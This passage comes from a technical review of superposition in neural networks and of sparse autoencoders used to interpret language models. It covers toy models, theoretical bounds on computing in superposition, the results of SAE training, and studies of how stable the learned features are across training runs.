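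They therefore gave the network a task that it couldn't do without the ReLU. Feature strengths now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output their absolute values:

h = ReLU(W₁f), ŷ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), a network without superposition needs two neurons per feature to compute |f|. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution. The main experiment had 100 features but 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features without superposition.

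When features were active on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, single-feature and polysemantic neurons coexisted, and the most important features were more likely to have their own neurons. Many neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so their strongest activations almost always indicated the same feature, while weaker ones were ambiguous. Interpretability researchers had already noticed the same pattern in language models.

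In one mechanism, a neuron detects positive values of f₁ and negative values of f₂ by computing ReLU(2f₁ − f₂/2). It contributes half its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If f₂ = −1 alone, the activation is 0.5, so the second output is correctly 1 and the first is wrong by only 0.25. If f₁ = 1 alone, the activation is 2, so the first output is correctly 1 but the second is wrong by 4. Another neuron that responds to positive f₁ can remove this error by subtracting 4 or more from the second output, because the final ReLU turns any negative result into zero.

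This experiment is the paper's strongest evidence for something earlier theory did not cover. The network computed new values without first giving each feature its own neurons, whereas compressed sensing deals with storing and recovering a sparse vector.

### Capacity and kurtosis

Adam Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research worked out when sharing is optimal in a simpler model with a quadratic loss. In the account by Shi and colleagues, they define a feature's capacity as

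Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

which is the same quantity as Dᵢ with its top and bottom multiplied by ‖wᵢ‖². Capacities add up to at most m, so a network in effect divides a budget of m dimensions among its features. The best division equalises the benefit of a little more capacity across all the features that receive a fraction of a dimension. The most important features get a full dimension and the least important get nothing.

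Whether the features in between share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which for features with a mean of zero is the average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f². When kurtosis is above 3, its value for a bell curve, a range of features each get a fraction of a dimension, and when it is below 3, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. Olshausen and Field had used kurtosis to measure how sparse their image codes were.

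Suppose a feature f is active on a proportion p of inputs and, when active, equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The averages of f² and f⁴ are both p, so the kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is less than one third. The same threshold appeared in the comparison of two on-off features sharing a neuron.

Sparsity matters in this model because it makes a feature usually small and occasionally large, and a feature can have this property without being exactly zero most of the time. The threshold holds for independent features under this loss, and it describes the best solution, which training may not find.

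### Storing features and computing new ones

The absolute-value network computes a function of each feature separately, but many computations combine features. The simplest combination is AND, which is 1 when two on-off features are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit compared the width needed to store such results with the width needed to compute them. Shi and colleagues summarise their argument.

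Storing n′ on-off features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log n′ if only a few are active at once. Suppose a network must be able to compute any list of n′ ANDs, in any order, depending on how its weights are set. There are n′! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(n′!) bits to specify one, or about 18.5 million bits for a million outputs. A single layer with m² eight-bit weights can hold that many only if m is at least about 1,500, whereas the number of dimensions needed to store a million features is a multiple of ln(1,000,000), which is about 14.

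In general, with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the width must grow at least as fast as √(n′ log n′). Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that nearly matches this bound when at most two inputs are active, with a width proportional to √n′ · log n′. The number of outputs a layer of width m can compute therefore grows roughly as m², although the number it can store grows exponentially.

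Kaarel Hänni and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, considered a different task, computing the AND of every pair of n features at once. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and has an offset of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its features are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features A and B approximates their AND. If each connection exists with probability 5%, the average is 1 when only A and B are active. It is about 0.05 when only A and a third feature are active, because about 5% of these neurons are also connected to the third feature. As with the ghosts in Rosenfeld and Touretzky's memory, the errors come from accidental overlaps and stay small as long as few features are active.

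| Task, with few features active | Width grows as |
|---|---|
| Store n′ on-off features | log n′ |
| Compute any requested list of n′ ANDs | at least √(n′ log n′), at most √n′ · log n′ |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of n features, each with its own input neuron | at most log⁸ n |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of n features that are in superposition | at most √n, times logarithmic factors |

The table's rows on all pairwise ANDs don't contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound, even though n features have about n²/2 pairs. The set of outputs is fixed, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The logarithmic factor can also be large. For a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, only 20 times smaller than the number of pairs.

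Errors also accumulate when one such layer feeds another, so Hänni and colleagues insert a correcting layer after each step to round the results and re-encode them. According to their proof sketch, a network of width about n^(2/3) · k² and twice the circuit's depth can then imitate a sparse circuit of width n on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

These constructions show which computations weights can carry out, but training may produce different weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Dan Alistarh and Shavit trained small networks on logical formulas and found codes in the weights much like Adler and Shavit's. The two inputs of an AND connect to the same set of neurons, and every neuron in the set computes the AND separately. These patterns were far more common than expected by chance. Accuracy broke down when a formula had more terms than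 the layer had room to encode this way.

A second set of experiments gave less encouraging evidence for computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a 50-neuron network, built by Braun and colleagues, that had to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the network's design had mixed a linear term into the target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the clean target and found that the network, like the comparison network, handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which gives large errors more weight, the network handled all 100 features, using five to seven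 neurons for each.

So training does not always produce computation in superposition, even when a suitable code exists. Elhage and colleagues' network did share neurons under squared error, but it computed a different function and its features had unequal importance. Nobody has worked out which tasks and losses lead to sharing.

Hänni and colleagues proved that even a suitable random layer makes all pairwise ANDs of its input features readable, with an error that shrinks as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. A readout may therefore recover "French and mentions a dog" from a layer even if the network never learned to compute that feature and never uses it.

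### Superposition and scaling laws

The evidence above comes from toy networks, mathematical constructions and small trained networks. For larger models, Elhage and colleagues offered only a consistency check. As their theory predicts, polysemantic neurons in the image network InceptionV1 become more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer.

Liu and colleagues (2025), as reported by Shi and colleagues, made the most direct connection to trained language models. They studied scaling laws, the regular way in which a network's loss falls as the network grows. If a network with m dimensions stores far more than m features, in directions spread roughly evenly, the squared overlap between two directions averages 1/m. Interference is then proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss if interference dominates it. Simulations of their toy model matched this prediction.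 When a few features are much more common than the rest, so that the probability of the ith feature falls steeply as i^(−α), the geometry changes and the loss falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)) instead.

They then fitted the loss of openly available language models of different widths and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width leaves 53% of the loss, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1. To connect this with superposition, they treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature. A model's last layer has a direction for every token in its vocabulary, and they measured the lengths and overlaps of these directions. Token frequencies fell off with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model predicts that loss scales as 1/m.

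The fitted exponent is close to the predicted value of 1, but falls short of it by more than twice the quoted uncertainty. The measurements cover only the last layer, where the features are known because they are tokens. Shi and colleagues point out that a match between exponents doesn't show what causes the scaling law, and propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

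### Who had the idea first

In their September 2022 text, Elhage and colleagues traced the idea of superposition to the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons in image networks and to a proposal by Cheung and colleagues to store several complete models in one set of weights. In the revised version, they instead credit the earliest reference they know of to Arora and colleagues and the extension of the idea to Goh, and they add a discussion of sparse coding.

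It also lists connections that readers had pointed out. One is frame theory, which studies overcomplete sets of directions and already called the triangle that the toy models learn the Mercedes-Benz frame. Another is vector symbolic architectures, which bind "red" to "circle" by multiplying long random vectors. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen, had called "computing in superposition" the distinguishing feature of these architectures a year before the toy models appeared.

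In vector symbolic architectures, "computing in superposition" means that one multiplication acts on every bound pair in a sum at once, using vectors and an operation chosen by a designer. In the absolute-value experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition", training determined the directions, and individual neurons did the computing. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that using random, nearly perpendicular vectors to hold many items in one sum was an established technique. Their new contribution was to show that training produces something similar.

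Casper's charge that polysemanticity and superposition are new names for entanglement is harder to settle by comparing dates. Elhage and colleagues had given a reason to distinguish the terms. Research on disentanglement usually starts from representations without a privileged basis and tries to impose one, so that each axis corresponds to one factor, such as lighting or rotation. Neurons already have a privileged basis, and many respond cleanly to a single feature. A polysemantic neuron is therefore an anomaly, and superposition is a hypothesis that would explain it.

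This explains why the two groups asked different questions, but it doesn't fully separate their subjects. The main toy model has no privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues themselves say that superposition can occur in word vectors, which also lack one. For such representations, the distinction has to rest on the number of features, as Chan argued. The revised paper comes close to this view when it suggests that disentanglement may be difficult because networks hold a great many rare features in superposition.

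A reader of Casper's post commented that groups often work on related ideas under different names, without obvious harm. The reader thought that working on the same topic is far more common than doing the same technical work, and that a charge of reinvention should name a specific result that was claimed as new but had already appeared in an earlier paper. Casper answered that the different terms had been personally confusing, and that the problem went beyond missing citations to a whole line of redundant research. Casper also asked what anybody gained from the separate terms.

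The reader's test is fair, and the charge fails it. Neither side named a disentanglement paper that contained the phase diagrams, the polytopes or the absolute-value network. The clearest match with an existing result, the leverage scores that Fred Zhang recognised, came from numerical linear algebra. The separate terms are also useful, because a rotation can remove polysemanticity but not superposition in the strict sense.

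Casper's argument about methods was stronger. Casper argued that disentanglement researchers had produced useful ways of building networks that are interpretable from the start, while interpretability researchers in AI safety had not. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that ideas from disentanglement might help in designing networks that resist superposition.

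## Sparse autoencoders on language models

Elhage and colleagues knew every feature in their toy networks because they had chosen them. Nobody knows W for a language model, so researchers have to estimate it from activation vectors alone. Since late 2022 their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Encoder, sparsifying function, decoder

An SAE first computes a score for each latent from the activation vector h:

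s = M(h − b) + c.

M is a matrix with one row per latent, c holds one offset per latent, and b is a learned vector that the decoder adds back at the end. A sparsifying function then turns most of the scores into zeros, which gives the code a. The decoder builds the reconstruction from the atoms d₁, d₂ and so on:

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

In the original design, training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to minimise

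‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The second term is the L1 penalty, and a larger λ produces a sparser code. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that this count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. As in Olshausen and Field's method, lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so SAEs keep every atom at length 1.

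Designs differ mainly in the function that makes the code sparse. In the basis pursuit example, the three atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each latent's score is the inner product of its atom with h, so if only the third feature is active, at strength 1, the scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If these scores were used as the code, all three features would seem present and the reconstruction would be twice as long as h.

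| Sparsifying function | Rule | Code at strength 1 | Code at strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with offsets of −0.8 | add the offset, then turn negative scores into zero | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | keep the k largest scores | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9 | keep scores above the threshold unchanged | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU activates the right latent but at the wrong strength, because the offset that keeps the other latents at zero also lowers this one's activation. Encoder weights with a larger norm can correct the activation at one strength but not at all of them, and the L1 penalty lowers activations further. JumpReLU avoids this by determining whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. Gated SAEs do the same with two parallel encoder computations.

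TopK needs no penalty, so there is no λ to tune. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, regardless of how much information it carries. BatchTopK fixes only the total across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

The rows of the encoder M also don't have to match the atoms. Bricken and colleagues found that when two atoms are similar, training tilts their encoder rows apart, so that one feature activates the other's latent less often. The readout vector (1, −0.75) separated the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in the same way. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its atom.

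### Latents that never fire

A ReLU latent that is zero on every input receives no gradient, so training can't revive it. Such dead latents waste much of a large SAE. Bricken and colleagues resampled them at four points in training. Each time, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They replaced each dead latent's atom with an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, rescaled to length 1. They also gave the latent small encoder weights so that it would disturb the others as little as possible.

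Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a gentler method at OpenAI to reduce the number of dead latents. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. With these measures, 7% of latents died in an SAE with 16 million latents, compared with up to 90% in their experiments without such measures.

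### Beside Olshausen and Field

| | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 by 16 patches of ten photographs | activations of 512 neurons in a small language model |
| Objective | squared error plus a sparsity penalty | squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative codes |
| Inference | a separate search for each patch | one pass through a trained encoder |
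| Scale | 192 atoms, about 400,000 patches | 512 to 131,072 atoms, 8 billion activation vectors |
| Test of success | recovery of known components, resemblance to cells in V1 | ratings of latents by a person and by a language model, effects on the model's output |

The researchers who brought SAEs to language models acknowledged that they had borrowed the method. Bricken and colleagues cited earlier work that applied sparse coding to word vectors and to BERT, and thanked Bruno Olshausen for commenting on their draft. Gao and colleagues credited TopK to Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder of 2013. One of Gao's coauthors, Gabriel Goh, had applied k-SVD to caption networks in 2016.

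Research on sparse autoencoders for language models added three things to earlier sparse coding. The first is scale, with about 20,000 times as many training examples in 2023 as in 1996. The second is automatic scoring, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had invented for neurons. One language model writes an explanation of each latent and another checks it. The third is systematic intervention on latents, which Goh had tried only on selected examples.

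### Artificial data first

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in 2022, a few months after the toy models appeared. They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and built each activation vector from about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on these vectors and measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest atom.

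Recovery was nearly complete for λ between about 0.03 and 0.3. It stayed nearly complete with up to eight times as many latents as features, although wider SAEs needed a larger λ. When λ was too small, the SAE reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong atoms.

Sharkey and colleagues were slightly surprised that such a simple method worked. By the standards of compressed sensing the problem was easy, since k ln(n/k) is only about 23 and the data had 256 dimensions. They cited a textbook proof by John Wright and Yi Ma that minimising an L1 penalty can recover the original components. But the proof concerns an optimisation method, so it was reasonable to test whether a one-pass encoder would also find the right atoms.

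They then trained SAEs on their own six-layer language model, where the true features were unknown. On the artificial data, they had found three indirect signs of good settings. Dead latents appeared once the SAE had more latents than there were features, the loss stayed flat over a range of λ, and SAEs of different sizes learned matching atoms. None of these signs was clear on the language model. Even the largest SAEs trained on a typical layer had no dead latents, so they tentatively guessed that the layer held over 100,000 features.

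Sharkey later regretted publishing that number because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that those SAEs had not trained for long enough. He also said his team had mistakenly divided the L1 penalty in the loss by the number of latents, which weakened it in wide SAEs, where it needed to be stronger.

### Pythia and automatic scores

Sharkey next supervised the project behind *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), in which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They described their task as "equivalent to the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning". Most of their SAEs worked on the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Training used 5 to 50 million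 activation vectors and took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

To score a latent, they gave GPT-4 five text fragments that activated it strongly and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 received only the description and predicted the latent's activations on ten other fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

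By this measure the latents were much easier to explain than single entries of the residual stream, random directions or principal components. Independent component analysis came closest and matched the SAE in layer 4. In the last layer the SAE was barely better than the alternatives. The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in layer 1 averaged 0.31. The best scored 0.57 (explained as "the number '5'" and, more weakly, personal names) and the worst −0.11 (explained as "actions performed by a subject or object").

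The scores can also be too high. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" gets a high score because it covers every case in which the latent fires, though it also covers many in which the latent does not. The problem is worse for rare and specific latents, since a random sample of text will seldom include the cases that would show a description to be too broad.

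Cunningham and colleagues also changed latents and watched the model's output. The model reads a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to somebody, and it should predict "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the code a′, and returned to the original sentence. There they changed a chosen set of latents to their recorded values:

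h′ = h + Σ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)dᵢ.

For the same number of changes, this brought the model's predictions closer to those for the "Vanessa" sentence than the same procedure with principal components did. The SAE's edits were also smaller.

The formula adds only the difference between the two codes, so it leaves in place the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend this form because replacing h with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of losing that part.

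The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can be large. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 40 equally likely next tokens.

Training SAEs on the layers' neurons was less successful. Many latents died, and sometimes the live ones no longer outnumbered the neurons. An SAE with fewer live latents than neurons cannot take features out of superposition, even if its latents are interpretable.

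### Why Anthropic chose a weak method

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, apply dictionary learning to models that do, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues tried all three at Anthropic and gave up on the first. They trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

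They explained this with a model that has a single on-off neuron. One of four features, A to D, is present on each input, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on a quarter of inputs and has to guess among three tokens on the rest. Its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training will tend to produce it.

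That left dictionary learning. The team tried several classic methods and reported "significant issues with overfitting", meaning that the methods fitted the particular activation vectors they were given at the expense of general structure. Classic methods are also hard to run on billions of vectors, and the team believed it needed that many to find the features of a model trained on varied text. In its experience, more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. So the team settled on the sparse autoencoder, which it called "a weak dictionary learning algorithm".

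*Towards Monosemanticity* also defends using a weak algorithm on the grounds that a stronger one might find features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder takes weighted sums and applies a ReLU, just as a layer of the model does, so a single latent is no more powerful than a neuron. The argument is less convincing for a whole SAE, which can read out far more features at once than a layer of the model can. The widest SAE had 131,072 latents, while the layer it was trained on had 512 neurons.

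Mendoza-Smith's experiments showed that the one-pass encoder is also less accurate than searching for each input's code separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that closing this gap would not prove that the codes are the intended features.

### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens, then fitted SAEs to 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 1 and 256 times as many latents as there were neurons. The team analysed in detail an SAE with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

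One latent responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's atom has sizeable entries for 27 neurons. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Fixing it at its highest observed value made the model generate text in Arabic script, even after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10. An SAE trained on a second transformer with different initial random weights contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of this one.

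They had picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, so they also sampled latents at random. One author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale that ran up to 14. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The sample had only 162 latents and neurons, but automatic scores also favoured latents. Given only an explanation of a latent, a language model could tell which tokens the latent makes more likely with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

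It is less clear how much of the layer the latents explain. Bricken and colleagues measured how much the language model's loss rose when they replaced the neurons' activations with zeros. Using the SAE's reconstruction instead of zeros avoided 79% of that increase with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. They advised treating both figures with great caution, partly because each further percentage point probably requires more latents than the last.

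### Production models in 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The largest SAE had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, according to Gao and colleagues. When the paper came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it and highlighted latents for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise.

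The best-known latent was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had increased the activation of this latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) praised such interventions but objected to naming the latent after the bridge. Most of the time the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so a label based on the strongest examples gives false confidence. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. Only a quarter of the tokens that barely activated their Arabic latent were in Arabic script.

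Gao and colleagues trained their SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the measure that Bricken and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues thought this figure overstated the reconstruction's quality, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They therefore estimated the compute needed to train a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. This was about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

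They found that, with the number of active latents fixed, reconstruction error fell as a power law in the number of latents, down to a nonzero floor. On GPT-4, the training data needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. Larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

However, a lower error does not always mean better features. With unlimited latents, an SAE could have an atom in every direction and reconstruct any activation vector with a single active latent, but the code would reveal nothing about the model. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem excludes this case by fixing the number of atoms, whereas the number of latents in an SAE trained on a language model is limited only by its designers' budget. Gao and colleagues therefore added other tests. In one, they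 checked, for each of 61 yes-or-no properties of text, such as sentiment, whether any single latent could predict it. Larger SAEs generally did better on these tests too.

### Use in 2026

According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs with an L1 penalty now serve mainly as a baseline for newer designs. JumpReLU and TopK are the most common choices for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Many researchers now download SAEs instead of training their own. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 provide JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, and Llama Scope provides TopK SAEs for a Meta model. Better reconstruction at the same sparsity has not reliably made SAEs more useful in later tasks, so the choice of design matters less than the early papers suggested.

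Lamsiyah and colleagues survey studies that use latents to analyse how models represent language, to classify and retrieve text, and to steer what a model writes. In one project, researchers removed language-specific components from each text's vector so that a multilingual search engine would match texts by meaning. In another, researchers strengthened such components to make a model answer in a chosen language.

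SAEs are best suited to exploration, when researchers don't know in advance which features to look for. Barez and colleagues consider supervised methods more direct when researchers can already name the concept, and researchers disagree about how often SAEs beat these simpler tools. Many researchers now use transcoders to study what a layer computes. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse code and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Its latents therefore describe a step of the computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe the activations at one point in the network.

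## Unstable, split and shrunken features

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and have latents that people find easy to label without having found the network's features. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem guarantees a single answer only under conditions that SAEs on language models don't meet, so different dictionaries may fit the same activations about equally well. The easiest way to check whether this happens is to train the same SAE twice and compare the dictionaries.

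### One model, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer of neurons in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to find the pairing between the two SAEs with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder rows and once for the atoms. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

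Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it fired. The latent paired with it in the second SAE fired on fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

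Other results are more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to the random seed. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in another. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that TopK SAEs learn stable dictionaries.

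Size probably explains much of the disagreement. Leask's SAEs had only 3,072 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty also agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training loss, which has many local optima, and conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the model's features.

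Some latents are much more reproducible than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the probability that another run contains a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

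Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. The two groups also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions mention a substring for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and a phrase for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

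Yet the unstable latents are not just noise. Their atoms fall mainly in a region of activation space that stays much the same from run to run, which suggests that different runs pick different axes for the same region. The region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, so finding it again in each run is weaker evidence than finding the same direction again would be. Still, given the uniqueness theorem, we would expect this pattern for features that are only ever active together.

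Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs and removed duplicates, as Arora and colleagues had done with word vectors. They then kept the most reproducible atoms and trained briefly, which produced an SAE that reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one. But Arora's runs had added little to each other, whereas the orphans in Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs would alone fill an SAE three times as wide.

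### One dictionary, two codes

Comparing the atoms of two SAEs is not enough to show that they agree, because the same atoms can produce different codes. For example, a dictionary might contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with two active at once. The activation vector (1.4, 1.4) is then 1.4 times the first atom plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the third and fourth. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore reconstruct the vector perfectly while sharing no active latents. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 2.8, but both codes satisfy a TopK rule with k = 2. This may be one reason why L1 SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

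Nelson and colleagues prove a general version. For any k of at least 2, there is a dictionary for which every encoder that uses the ambiguous atoms has an equally accurate alternative with different active latents. They note that this is well known in sparse coding. The four atoms fail the spark condition because any three of them are linearly dependent. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but the one in the proof is extreme, with all its atoms in a k-dimensional subspace. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained SAEs come close to this.

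Checking restricted isometry for every possible set of atoms is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for the sets that occur. They combine the latents active on one input with those active on another and test whether the dictionary nearly preserves the length of codes that use only these latents. For atoms of length 1, they measure how far a set falls short by adding up the squared cosines between all ordered pairs of different atoms in it and dividing by the number of atoms. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, with 40 active latents per token and 768 dimensions, the score was 0.18. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768, or 0.10, so the atoms in these sets overlap considerably more than random ones.

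Their main theorem says that if two SAEs meet the relaxed condition, reconstruct nearly perfectly and have sufficiently varied codes, then their dictionaries and codes nearly match, apart from order and sign. The difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. While rewriting the proof for the proof checker Lean, they found that one assumption about varied codes was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The theorem guarantees that the runs match each other, but the shared codes may not be the network's own.

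On Pythia-160M, the atoms of two TopK SAEs looked fairly stable, with an average cosine of 0.81 between matched pairs, but the sets of active latents had an overlap of only 0.40 (the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either). With 40 latents active in each SAE, about 23 match.

### What one pass cannot compute

Some of the disagreement could come from the encoder, which must estimate a code in one step. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun studied this problem in 2010, before anyone used SAEs on language models. According to Nelson and colleagues, the pair found that a linear map followed by a simple function was not expressive enough to predict good sparse codes, even with a fixed dictionary and the correct codes as training examples. They instead used an encoder that makes several passes. Each pass adds a learned weighted sum of the previous code to the scores,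 so active latents can lower the scores of others that overlap with them. Olshausen and Field's inference rule contains the same kind of subtraction.

A case with three features shows why one pass is not enough. Their directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie 120° apart in a plane, their strengths are non-negative, and at most two are active at once. Each activation vector h then has exactly one code, because it lies between two neighbouring directions. A one-pass latent for the first feature depends on h only through u · h, where u is its encoder row. To return the first feature's strength regardless of the other two, it needs u · w₂ = 0 and u · w₃ = 0. But the three directions add up to zero, so u · w₁ is also zero and the latent does not respond to its own feature.

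*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that an amortisation gap always exists when at least two features can be active and n exceeds m, even if W satisfies the restricted isometry property and compressed sensing can recover the code. The scores are linear functions of m numbers, so they lie in an m-dimensional slice of the n-dimensional space of codes, and a function that acts on each score separately can't undo the compression. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to noisy data. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is active. This proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs but not TopK, where a latent's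 activity also depends on the other latents' scores.

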